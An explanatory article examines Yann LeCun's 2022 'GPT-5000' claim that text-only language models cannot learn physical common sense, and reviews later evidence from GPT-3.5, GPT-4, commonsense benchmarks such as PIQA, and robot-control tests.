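# Yann LeCun's "GPT-5000" claim about physical common sense, and how later language models answered it

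## What LeCun said in January 2022, and why

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or next words in text. Developers usually then tune it to answer questions. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a system can learn physical common sense, the everyday knowledge of how objects behave, such as that unsupported things fall, from text alone. In January 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said in an interview that no model trained purely on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year people were asking new models about his example and citing the answers as evidence against him.

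LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He became known for convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. At the time of the interview he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He is still a professor there and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

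LeCun made the remark about the table in *Yann LeCun* (2022), an interview released on 22 January 2022 as episode 258 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. ChatGPT was still ten months away, and the best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 learned from about 500 billion words of text, with no images, video or sound. By the estimate in DeepLearning.AI's *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure to other data*, a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would get through about 130 million words a year, and so would need almost 4,000 years to read all of GPT-3's training text.

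### Learning by filling in blanks

LeCun had for years advocated self-supervised learning, the method behind GPT-3. Developers hide part of the data and train a network to predict the hidden part from the rest, so nobody has to label anything by hand. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he described a version for text in which developers remove about a tenth of the words from a passage and a very large network learns to restore them. Models like GPT-3 use a closely related method, in which the network receives the first few words of a sentence and predicts the next one (Quanta Magazine, 2022).

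His example was a sentence about a cat chasing a blank in the kitchen, where only a few words make sense, most obviously "mouse". If the chase happens in the savanna and both animals' names are left blank, the hunter may be a lion or a cheetah and the prey a zebra or a wildebeest. The network cannot determine which, so it gives a score to every word in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 and turns the scores into probabilities.

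Prediction attracted LeCun because it gives a system so much information to learn from. A system that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) occasionally gets a single number, meaning roughly "good" or "bad". A system that learns from labelled pictures gets somewhat more, since a choice among 1,000 categories carries just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). A system that predicts the next stretch of a video gets the entire stretch as its correction.

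He thought infants learn in much this way. In their first months they can hardly act on the world, so they mostly watch it, and the background knowledge they build up may be the basis of common sense. That knowledge would also explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager already knows what happens to a car that turns towards a cliff. A trial-and-error system without that knowledge would have to go over the edge thousands of times to learn it. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra called common sense the "dark matter" of artificial intelligence because they hypothesized that it makes up most of the intelligence in people and animals.

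LeCun calls what the infant acquires a world model, an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. If the state is a phone on a table and the action is a push on the table, a good world model predicts that both the phone and the table will move. It also fills in what the senses miss. LeCun told Fridman that he could not predict Fridman's next word, but knew that Fridman would not "dematerialize" and turn up three metres down the hall.

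The method LeCun favoured was working superbly on text, where he thought there was little physics to learn, but badly on video, where he thought a machine could learn physics. A program can score every word in a dictionary as a possible next word, but it cannot list every frame that might follow a clip. LeCun said nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to represent the visual world just by watching video. LeCun and Manyika record him saying that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years beforehand, and that he was surprised by how well a simple form of prediction worked for text.

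### The table and "GPT-5000"

The passage that people later quoted begins about 57 minutes into the Lex Fridman Podcast episode. Fridman had asked how far self-supervised methods for images could go. LeCun replied that if researchers could use similar methods to train a system to predict video, they would have a path towards "some level" of physical common sense. He added that learning how the world works through a rich channel like vision was a necessary step towards real artificial intelligence.

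"I believe in grounded intelligence," LeCun said. Grounding connects words to perceiving the world they describe or acting in it; a child who learns the word "table" has seen tables and bumped into them. LeCun therefore did not think anyone could make a machine intelligent purely from text. He said the information about the world in text is "tiny compared to what we need to know".

He then brought up Cyc, which the automatic transcript renders as "site project". Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, and its staff spent decades entering everyday facts by hand as logical statements, hoping that enough of them would produce common sense. LeCun called the approach "basically hopeless". In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 36), he had argued that such systems depend on human experts to encode what they know, which he thought "essentially impractical", and that manipulating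 symbols by logic does not fit the way neural networks learn. Brachman and Levesque (2022) similarly concluded in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that no number of commonsense fragments adds up to a system with humanlike common sense.

But Cyc is weak evidence about GPT-3. Its staff had to think of each fact and write it down. A language model learns from more text than any team could enter by hand, written for other purposes, and it can pick up patterns that no author set out to record.

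LeCun then described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. He said it is "completely obvious" to the listener that the object will move with the table, because it is sitting on it. He added, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He said a machine trained on text might be "as powerful as it could be", a "GPT 5000 or whatever it is", but "it's never going to learn about this". He concluded that the information is "just not present in any text".

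The number 5000 stands for any amount of further progress on the same kind of model. LeCun objected to what the model is trained on, so in his view a larger network or more computing power would make no difference.

### The steps of the argument

LeCun was talking off the cuff, and the few sentences run together three statements. Set out in logical order, they are:

1. No text explains that the object moves with the table.
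2. So the information is in no text.
3. So no text-only model can learn it, at any scale.

LeCun qualified his claim about what people have written with "I believe", but he did not qualify "never". Yet his conclusion can be no more certain than the premise that supports it, which is a guess about everything anyone has ever written. A single physics primer or children's book containing the right sentence would make that premise false.

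Text can also contain information about a fact that no text explains. LeCun's own account of the savanna sentence gives an example. He and Misra had written for Meta AI that, to fill in the blanks, the system has to learn that lions and cheetahs can chase antelope while cats chase mice in the kitchen. Presumably very few documents explain that house cats do not hunt mice on the savanna. The network learns this from which words appear together. LeCun gave Fridman no reason why tables and the things on them should be different. Experiments are needed to measure how much unstated physics can be learned from text.

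Even if no text contained the information, LeCun's "never" would not quite follow, because a model might work out the answer from other things it had learned, such as general statements about friction or stories about trays and carts. Ruling that out would require an argument about what language models can infer, but in this passage LeCun discussed only what their training data contain.

LeCun made a broad claim and a narrower one in the interview. He first claimed that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. He then introduced the table with the words "let me take an example", and claimed that no text-only model, however powerful, would learn the answer to the table question.

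A single text-only model that had really learned the answer would therefore refute the narrow claim. The broad claim would lose an example but could still be true, because it rests on a judgement that text holds only a small part of what an intelligent being has to know. Many obvious facts could appear in text without contradicting that judgement. LeCun later put figures on the comparison. Still, he chose the table as a case where the gap was supposed to be obvious, and if he was wrong about it, it becomes harder to trust anyone's intuition about which facts text leaves out.

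He also made the broad case in print without using the table example. In *AI and the limits of language*, an essay for Noema Magazine, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning responded to a Google engineer who had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person. They argued that much of human knowledge is not linguistic. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* cites one of their examples, an IKEA manual that uses only drawings to show how to assemble furniture.

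### Fridman's objection

In the Lex Fridman Podcast exchange, Fridman questioned whether the table fact had to stay missing from text, though he did not dispute that it was missing. He described the dream behind Cyc as having perhaps 10 million such facts to give a machine a head start, like a parent guiding a child. He granted that people don't need a parent to tell them that the phone will move with the table, but said they get plenty of guidance in other ways, so some kind of shortcut might be possible.

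LeCun replied, "What about cat? The cat knows that." When Fridman suggested that cats had evolved the knowledge, LeCun said they learned it, as people do. Earlier in the conversation he had said that cats have a "fantastic" model of intuitive physics with about 800 million neurons, and that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He therefore ranked the basic physics of the world first on the list of problems to solve, and whatever separates human from animal intelligence 634th. He argued that this difference appeared within the last million years and involves less than 1% of the genome, so it cannot be all that complicated.

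The cat example shows that physical common sense does not depend on language, since an animal can acquire it without reading any facts. It does not show that a machine could never acquire it from written facts. Fridman was asking whether a machine could, and the narrow claim is that it could not. Cats also may not learn all of their physics. About forty minutes earlier, LeCun had conceded that where individuals do not learn such models, evolution has learned them for them.

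### The alternative he proposed

A month later, on 23 February 2022, LeCun previewed a design for machines that would learn physics by watching. He published the full version in June as a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". Wollowski (2024) notes, in lecture slides of the same title, that the paper also contains LeCun's view that there is a limit to what developers can achieve by scaling (adding parameters, data and training time).

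The design has six modules, of which the world model is the most complex. Given the present state *s*[*t*] and a proposed action *a*[*t*], the world model predicts the next state:

*s*[*t* + 1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*])

Another module proposes sequences of actions, and a third assigns each predicted state a cost. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, carries out its first action and plans again.

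LeCun proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, to get around the problem of infinitely many video frames. One network turns a clip into an abstract summary, another does the same for the clip that follows, and a predictor learns to get from the first summary to the second. The summaries can leave out whatever nobody could predict. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees beside the road. When more than one future is possible, an extra variable represents the possibilities. In Wollowski's example, a car comes to a fork and the variable represents left or right. The training also has to prevent the networks from producing the same summary for every clip, because the predictor would then always be right without learning anything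 about the video.

Babies learn at around nine months that unsupported objects fall, and LeCun hoped that a stack of JEPAs could learn such things from video and some interaction with its surroundings. This was still a plan in February 2022, when Meta AI wrote that many parts of the architecture were undefined and that the effort came with "no guarantees of success". In June 2023, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) still listed virtual assistants that learn reliable world models among the things society lacked.

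## Putting the table question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Anyone with an account could now type in the table question, and people soon reported that the models got it right.

These reports are weak evidence. They survive mainly as screenshots and second-hand remarks, and there seems to be no published first-hand trial that gives the date, the model version, the full prompt and the full answer. People can no longer run such a trial on GPT-4, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its API on 23 October 2026. Both models could very probably answer the question, which is easy compared with other things they did, but how often they got it right and how much the wording mattered can only be guessed.

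### Aschenbrenner's footnote

Many readers learned of the GPT-5000 remark from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that sceptics keep claiming deep learning "won't be able to do X" and that events quickly prove them wrong. In a supporting footnote, he gives LeCun as the first example, writing that LeCun predicted in 2022 that even GPT-5000 "won't be able to reason about physical interactions ...". He adds, "GPT-4 obviously does it with ease a year later."

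Aschenbrenner gives neither a prompt nor an answer. His paraphrase is also much broader than the narrow claim, since reasoning about physical interactions could include anything from stacking plates to repairing an engine. It omits the restriction to text, which wrongly makes LeCun look like a sceptic about deep learning in general. LeCun's own proposed architecture relies on deep networks.

Still, if Aschenbrenner is right about GPT-4, the example fell almost at once.

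The same footnote contains a better-documented case. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 had earned a D on his economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Caplan's test had an exam paper and a marking scale, and he marked it himself after betting money against an A. Nobody seems to have set up anything comparable for the table question.

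### An ice cube in a box

The nearest published trial with a complete prompt and answer is in Spanish: *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) reports a question put to ChatGPT running GPT-4. In the question, someone drops an ice cube into a glass of water, puts the glass in a black box and carries the box to the living room. There they take out the glass, pour its contents on the floor and put the glass back in the box. They then set the box on the kitchen counter. Where is the ice cube now, and where will it be in twenty minutes?

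GPT-4 answered that the ice was on the living room floor and would probably be a puddle there in twenty minutes, depending on the room's temperature.

The box carries the glass and the glass carries the ice, much as a table carries a phone. But the prompt does not mention the ice again until the final question, and the ice stops moving with the glass when the person empties it. A model that had learned only that things go where their container goes would have put the ice in the kitchen, so this test is somewhat harder than LeCun's. It is still one question with one answer, and the paper concedes that shallow reasoning or pattern recognition might be enough to pass it.

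### Why GPT-3.5 is the cleaner test

LeCun's claim was about models trained only on text. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on images, and has not disclosed how many, so a defender of LeCun can argue that GPT-4 learned about tables from photographs. The public could not upload pictures to GPT-4 in March 2023, but this doesn't affect the argument because LeCun's claim concerns what a model learns from.

That reply doesn't work for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI described as trained on a blend of text and code. Code counts as text here. In later training, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and those people certainly had experience of pushing tables. But they gave the model only more text and some ratings, not the rich sensory input that LeCun thought necessary.

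It also seems unlikely that images made the difference for GPT-4 on the table question, which is about as simple as a physical question can be. In its launch announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #4*, OpenAI said that the distinction between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears once a task is complex enough. A few dated transcripts from GPT-3.5 would therefore be stronger evidence against LeCun's claim than any number of transcripts from GPT-4.

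### Training cutoffs and contamination

A model can also pass a test because the question or its answer was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the problems in the exams used to test it.

OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff of the GPT-3.5 model in ChatGPT, about four months before the podcast interview came out, so the transcript cannot have been in the data for the model's first stage of training. For GPT-4, OpenAI said that the vast majority of the data ended in the same month but that a small amount was more recent, so there is a remote possibility that the data included the transcript.

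Training cutoffs do not apply to later tuning, so someone who had heard the podcast could have written a sample answer about a table in 2022. Scott Alexander addressed a similar suspicion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published simple prompts that earlier models got wrong, and Alexander put them verbatim to a later version of GPT-3. He also added a similar question of his own for each, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it had not. A later LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reports that GPT-4 also answered Marcus's prompts correctly, and links to the responses. Checking the table question for hand-patching would have required testing similar questions in the same way, which would have taken an afternoon.

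The exact question is nearly useless for testing newer models because the answer may be in their training data. LeCun said what happens to the object while arguing on Fridman's podcast that no text contained that fact, and the transcript is on the web.

Introductory physics courses commonly ask how hard a truck can accelerate before a crate on its flatbed starts to slide, which is much the same problem as the table question. If GPT-3.5 learned its answer from such textbook exercises, its success would be little evidence of general physical common sense. It would still count against LeCun's narrower claim that the information is in no text at all.

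### When the object does not ride along

The object does not always move with the table, and the exceptions suggest better questions. Suppose an object of mass *m* rests on a level table that accelerates sideways at *a*. Friction is the only horizontal force on the object. To keep up, the object needs a force *ma*, and friction can supply at most *μmg*, where *μ* is the coefficient of static friction and *g* is 9.8 m/s². The mass cancels, and the object rides along as long as

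*a* ≤ *μg*

With a coefficient of 0.4, friction can accelerate the object at up to about 3.9 m/s². The object therefore moves with the table if a push accelerates the table at 1 m/s², but slips if a jerk accelerates it at 6 m/s². Once the object slips, a slightly lower coefficient applies, say 0.3, and friction accelerates the object at only 2.9 m/s². After a fifth of a second, the table has moved 12 cm and the object about 6 cm, so the object has moved forward relative to the room but backward relative to the table. A magician uses the same effect to whip a cloth from under the dishes.

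A ball behaves differently even when the push is gentle. Friction at the bottom of the ball pushes it forward and sets it spinning. If a solid ball rolls without slipping, its centre accelerates at two-sevenths of the table's acceleration, so when the table accelerates at 1 m/s², the ball accelerates backward relative to the table at about 0.7 m/s².

| Change to the question | What happens |
|---|---|
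| Someone pushes the table gently | The object moves with the table |
| Someone jerks the table at 6 m/s² | The object slips and ends up further back on the table |
| The object is a ball | It rolls towards the trailing edge and may fall off |
| The object hangs from the ceiling, just above the table | It stays where it is |
| Someone glues the object down and jerks the table | It moves with the table as long as the glue holds |
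| The table, moving at 1 m/s with the object on it, stops dead | The object slides on for about 17 cm |

A model that has only learned to output that things on tables move with them would get the first and fifth rows right and the others wrong. The hanging object is probably the most useful variant, because the sentence still mentions a table, an object and a push, but the object doesn't touch the table. A model could reproduce the friction formula and still miss the lack of contact.

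No published trial of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on such a set appears to exist, but related experiments give reason to expect some failures. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements gave GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle about working out someone's birthday. Its answers were flawless with the original wording but seriously flawed after incidental changes. In *Testing GPT-4 spatial reasoning and comprehension*, Trencseni (2023) recalls that the older GPT-3 did fairly well on some spatial tasks, perhaps because they resembled its training data, but could not answer any questions about people standing in a room. Neither result is about tables, but in both cases success on familiar material was a poor predictor of performance on the rest.

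### The gear puzzle

LeCun moved on to another mechanical question on Twitter in March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out. The exchange is known largely from screenshots and retellings, so the details may be inaccurate. He first described a row of gears, each meshed with the next, and asked which way one would turn if another turned clockwise. GPT-4 solved it.

LeCun responded with a harder version. Gears numbered 1 to 7 sit on axles spaced evenly around a circle, and each meshes with the gears on both sides. He asked which way gear 7 would turn if gear 3 turned clockwise.

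Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. From gear 3 through 4, 5 and 6 to gear 7, the direction flips four times, so gear 7 should turn clockwise, like gear 3. Going the other way, through 2 and 1, the direction flips three times, so gear 7 should turn anticlockwise. It cannot do both, so no gear turns. The same happens in any closed ring with an odd number of gears.

In the usual retelling, GPT-4 first said which direction the gears would turn. Another user then told it to reason carefully, step by step, and added that Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AIs like it, had posed the problem. With that addition, GPT-4 answered correctly that the gears could not turn.

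It is hard to learn much from the story, which is often taken as a joke at LeCun's expense. The user changed at least two things at once, and a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so the second attempt might have succeeded without the mention of LeCun. It does suggest that GPT-4's first answer understated what the model could work out. The puzzle also contains a trap, because it asks for a direction when there is none. The BIS economists complained that GPT-4 would always give an answer, even when there was none.

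Another weakness of the gear puzzle as a test of physical common sense is that someone who had never seen a gear could solve it by counting, knowing only that neighbouring gears turn opposite ways. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models judged pictures of gears very accurately, and suggests this is because a gear system reduces to a few fixed rules like that one.

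Training on images does not guarantee that a model will learn the rule, and a model that has learned it may still fail to apply it. In *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026), a multimodal model shown three gears reversed the direction at the first contact but not at the second. *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems* (2026) showed small models a central gear driving two identical smaller ones and asked which of the two turned faster. They turn at the same speed, but one model made up a difference in the number of teeth, and another said that one of the small gears was driving the rest. These are small or baseline models, well behind the best of 2026.

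### What one correct answer can establish

The table question has few plausible answers (the object moves, stays put or falls over), so a model could pick the right one by luck. If it answers correctly with some fixed probability each time, a single success rules out, at the usual 95% level, only probabilities below 5%. Ten successes in ten independent attempts rule out probabilities below 74%, and twenty in twenty rule out those below 86%. A screenshot is weaker evidence than one random attempt, because people tend to post the answers that support their point.

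If GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered the question correctly, that would be enough to refute the narrow claim, whether the model learned the fact from a direct statement or inferred it from other text. Repeating the same question would not show that the model can apply the fact when the object is a ball or the table stops suddenly.

Asking a model to explain its answer is a less reliable check than it seems. The computer scientists Vijay Saraswat and Ernest Davis discussed ChatGPT's answers about a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase, where the model must decide what "it" refers to. ChatGPT chose correctly in both versions of the sentence, but in one it explained that the suitcase must be too small because the sentence did not mention the suitcase's size. Davis called this nonsense, since the sentence gave the size of neither object. A model can also produce a faultless paragraph on friction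 that it has more or less copied. It is more informative to leave out the request for an explanation, change the question so that the object hangs from the ceiling, and see whether the answer changes.

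## What wider tests show about physical knowledge learned from text

### Facts that no sentence states

LeCun argued that a text-only model could not learn what happens to the object on the table because no text explains it. But writers often convey a physical fact while describing something else. Sentences like these are common in novels and news reports:

- She put two cups on the tray, carried it into the garden and handed one to her brother.
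- The porter loaded the suitcases onto a trolley and wheeled them to the taxi.
- He left his book on a table in the train at York, and the guard found it there in Edinburgh.
- The train braked hard and her tea slid off the table into her lap.

None of them contains a rule about moving surfaces. But in the first, the woman can hand over a cup in the garden only if the cups went there with the tray. A network learning to predict the words after "garden" will do better if it somehow keeps track of where the cups are. The same goes for the suitcases and the book. The network could store these as separate facts, but a single pattern covers them all: things resting on a moving surface move with it. That pattern also applies to sledges, ferries and a table that someone pushes.

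The spilled tea is an exception. The tea was travelling with the train and kept moving when the train slowed down. A model needs sentences like this to answer harder versions of the table question correctly, such as the one in which the table stops suddenly.

So text contains the information even if no sentence states it directly. Whether a network extracts it depends partly on how often people write sentences that imply it.

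### Green bananas

People rarely state the obvious, such as that a banana is yellow. Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) points out that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

The same problem may affect text about tables. People write about a vase falling when someone bumps a table, but hardly ever about one staying on. A model that only counted such reports might predict that pushing a table usually breaks something.

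To measure the effect, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours, then compared the answers with the books. A colour word came directly before about 20% of mentions of things that come in any colour, such as shirts, but under 6% of mentions of things with one typical colour, such as carrots. Picking the colour that appeared most often with an object in the books gave the right answer for 44% of the single-colour objects. The text-only models of the time did no better. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, got 40%, and RoBERTa got 43%.

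Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias "inherently limits" training on text alone. They found that adding images reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) extended the comparison to shapes and materials. Multimodal models again did better, but all the models showed some reporting bias. Making them larger did not help much.

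But these were small models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test with GPT-3 and with Google's PaLM, both text-only, in several sizes. They showed each model five worked examples before asking about an object. The results for single-colour objects were:

| Method | Parameters | Correct colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting word pairs in books | none | 44% |
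| GPT-3, smallest | about 350 million | 20% |
| GPT-3, second smallest | about 1.3 billion | 32% |
| GPT-3, second largest | about 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3, largest | about 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM, smallest | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM, middle | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM, largest | 540 billion | 81% |

This is the best evidence here against LeCun's view that scale makes no difference. Models in the same family generally learn from the same text, so the larger ones probably learned more from the same sentences. Over all 521 objects, the correlation between the model's answers and people's judgements rose from 0.53 for the smallest PaLM to 0.66 for the largest, while the correlation with the book counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest model's mistakes and considered only one a clear error, its answer that picnic baskets are red.

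However, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM got only 53%. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have read longer passages that state an object's colour outright, which counts of neighbouring words would miss. That would make the result weaker evidence of inference, but the models would still have learned the colours from text.

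The same bias affects people who have to learn colours from language. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the inadequate information in sighted people's speech. Some facts may be hard for anyone to learn from words. Colour is also a fixed property of an object, and a model could get every colour in the test right without being able to predict what happens when something moves.

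### Cold soup and a broken retest

Tests of everyday situations are closer to LeCun's example. In 2020 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories and judged how sensibly it continued them. In one story, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

Scott Alexander's 2022 retest included six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed. In Astral Codex Ten, he counted four clearly right answers from the newer version and gave it half a mark for a fifth. This time it suggested taking the legs off the table. It also got between five and seven right out of nine older prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander argued that each failure Marcus found tended to disappear with the next, larger model.

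Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures and so could detect improvement but not deterioration. This is a serious flaw. If a model gets half of such prompts right more or less at random, it will get about three of six earlier failures right on a retest even if it has not improved.

They reran the whole set in June 2022 on text-davinci-002, a text-only model. It succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts, failed on 32 and gave flawed answers to 8. Its success rate was 50%, against 45% for GPT-3 in 2020, but chance could easily produce a five-point difference with so few prompts. Some answers were worse. GPT-3 had correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined, but the newer model's answer was five.

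The answers to the physical prompts show an uneven grasp of objects. When a sack of potatoes was lying on a bag of flour, the model said to lift the potatoes off, but when a restaurant forgot to bring a spoon for cold soup, the model repeatedly suggested a fork. The overall score is only a rough guide to physical common sense because some of the 80 prompts concern other things, such as the dates in a photograph of dead painters or whether somebody catches a train.

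GPT-4 later answered Marcus's prompts correctly, so Alexander's forecast held up better than his method. He also bet a reader called Vitor that scale would fix such errors. Vitor thought the errors showed that the models lacked an internal world model. But the bet was about image generators, so its outcome has little bearing on what models can learn from text.

### Drying your feet with your glasses

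Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs to dry his feet. He could use his shirt, but not his glasses. Everybody knows this, though few people have ever read it. Psychologists call the uses an object allows its affordances. Unusual affordances make a good test because the answer is unlikely to appear in any book.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and two smaller models on 18 such scenarios, written for a psychology experiment published in 2000. It measured the surprisal of words, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a word. Less probable words have higher surprisal, and a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. If a model has learned what shirts and glasses are good for, "glasses" should have a higher surprisal than "shirt".

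GPT-3 passed this part of the test, but the smaller models did not. It also showed no significant difference between the shirt and a towel, even though people mention towels far more often in connection with drying. This suggests that it was relying on more than word association. Jones and colleagues describe how this might work with a warm thermos, which can press the wrinkles out of a skirt. If people write about warm thermoses much as they write about irons, a model could apply what it has learned about irons to thermoses.

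But GPT-3 had learned affordances only patchily, and it still fell well short of people. The researchers asked 123 students to rate how sensible each scenario was. Whether the object could do the job explained 34% of the variation in the ratings, while GPT-3's best surprisal measure explained only 13%.

In an article for The Conversation in April 2023, Arthur Glenberg, who had designed the original scenarios, and Cameron Jones described three that GPT-3 got wrong. It ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun above a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. GPT-4 got all three right, which would happen one time in eight by guessing. Glenberg and Jones could not repeat the full analysis because GPT-4's word probabilities were not available. They thought GPT-4 might have improved because of its size, its training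 on images or earlier exposure to the questions.

They then found a question that GPT-4 got wrong. It answered that a cup would hold water better than a light bulb if both had their bottoms cut off. The bulb would work better because it forms a small bowl when turned over, while the cup becomes an open tube.

A blog post from around the same time, xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, describes a different kind of test. People had picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects, and the blogger gave the models the same objects as words. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority 55% of the time and GPT-4 63%, where chance is 33% and the best possible score is about 92%. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, GPT-4 picked the anchor because it was heavy. The blogger takes this as a sign that basic facts about objects go unsaid online. However, the task has no correct answers, and the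 people saw pictures while the models did not. GPT-4 could have learned that anchors and recorders are man-made and still chosen by weight.

### PIQA

A larger benchmark allows comparisons over several years. For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to think of a practical goal, a method that works and a similar method that does not. One question is how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release the squeeze, so that suction lifts the yolk. The wrong answer is to keep pushing. In roughly 60% of the questions, the two answers differ by only a word or two. The researchers also used a program to remove questions that a model could answer from superficial features of the wording.

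Random guessing would score 50%. After training on about 16,000 of the questions, the original GPT got 69% of the test questions right, Google's BERT 67% and RoBERTa 77%. People got 95%, based on a majority vote among annotators who had passed a qualifying test. Bisk and colleagues attributed the gap to reporting bias, since hardly anyone writes that it is a bad idea to apply eyeshadow with a toothpick.

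Text-only models have since closed much of the gap on PIQA. OpenAI reported about 83% for GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepSeek reported about 85% for V3-Base, the base for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Neither company trained its model specifically for PIQA, but the questions have been public for years, so some may have been in the training data and raised the scores.

*Global PIQA* (2025) describes a successor to PIQA built by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. For most of it, they wrote new questions directly in 136 languages and dialects, often about local food or customs. They also translated 103 questions on more general topics, each with four possible answers, into 131 languages and dialects. Some commercial models averaged more than 90% across languages. In May 2026, a third-party leaderboard from LLM Stats ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first with 93.4%.

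The averages hide large differences between languages. On the translated questions, even the best commercial model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. Physical facts are the same in every language, so most of that gap must come from the model's command of the language rather than its grasp of physics. Any verbal test has this problem, because a model can know a fact and still miss the question. Some of the leading models on *Global PIQA* are also multimodal, so their scores cannot show how much of this knowledge came from text.

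### Do pictures help?

In *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics*, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024) compared text-only and multimodal models directly by giving them the same problem. The model had to work out how to get to the top of a platform two metres high. It could jump one metre and had two cubes, a ball and a cylinder, each about a metre across.

The study treated ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA 2 as text-only models and compared them with LLaVA, which combines a LLaMA-based language model with an image model and was also given a picture of the scene. The small version of LLaMA 2 proposed putting a cube on the ball and the cylinder on the cube, and counted the ball as half a metre high. LLaVA also proposed stacking objects on the ball, even though it had learned from images.

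The researchers built the proposed structures in a simulator and recorded what share of the objects stayed in place. When the models could answer at length, the share was 50% for LLaVA, 33% for ChatGPT and 0% for the small LLaMA 2. When they were limited to one sentence, ChatGPT rose to 67% and LLaVA stayed at 50%. These differences mean little with so few trials, but there is no sign that images solved the problem. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy concluded that the models knew facts about individual objects, such as that balls are round, but could not combine those facts.

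Their decision to accept only three-object staircases as correct is doubtful. By the numbers in the prompt, a single cube should be enough, since someone standing on it could jump the remaining metre. Balancing a cube on a ball would still be a mistake.

These are old models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, two openly available text-only models from 2025, reason at length before answering and would make much better subjects. They would still be imperfect, because a text-only model could gain some knowledge from images if its developer trained it partly on text written by a multimodal model.

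### Language models with bodies

The strongest models of 2026 can do more than answer questions about objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from November in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

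OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

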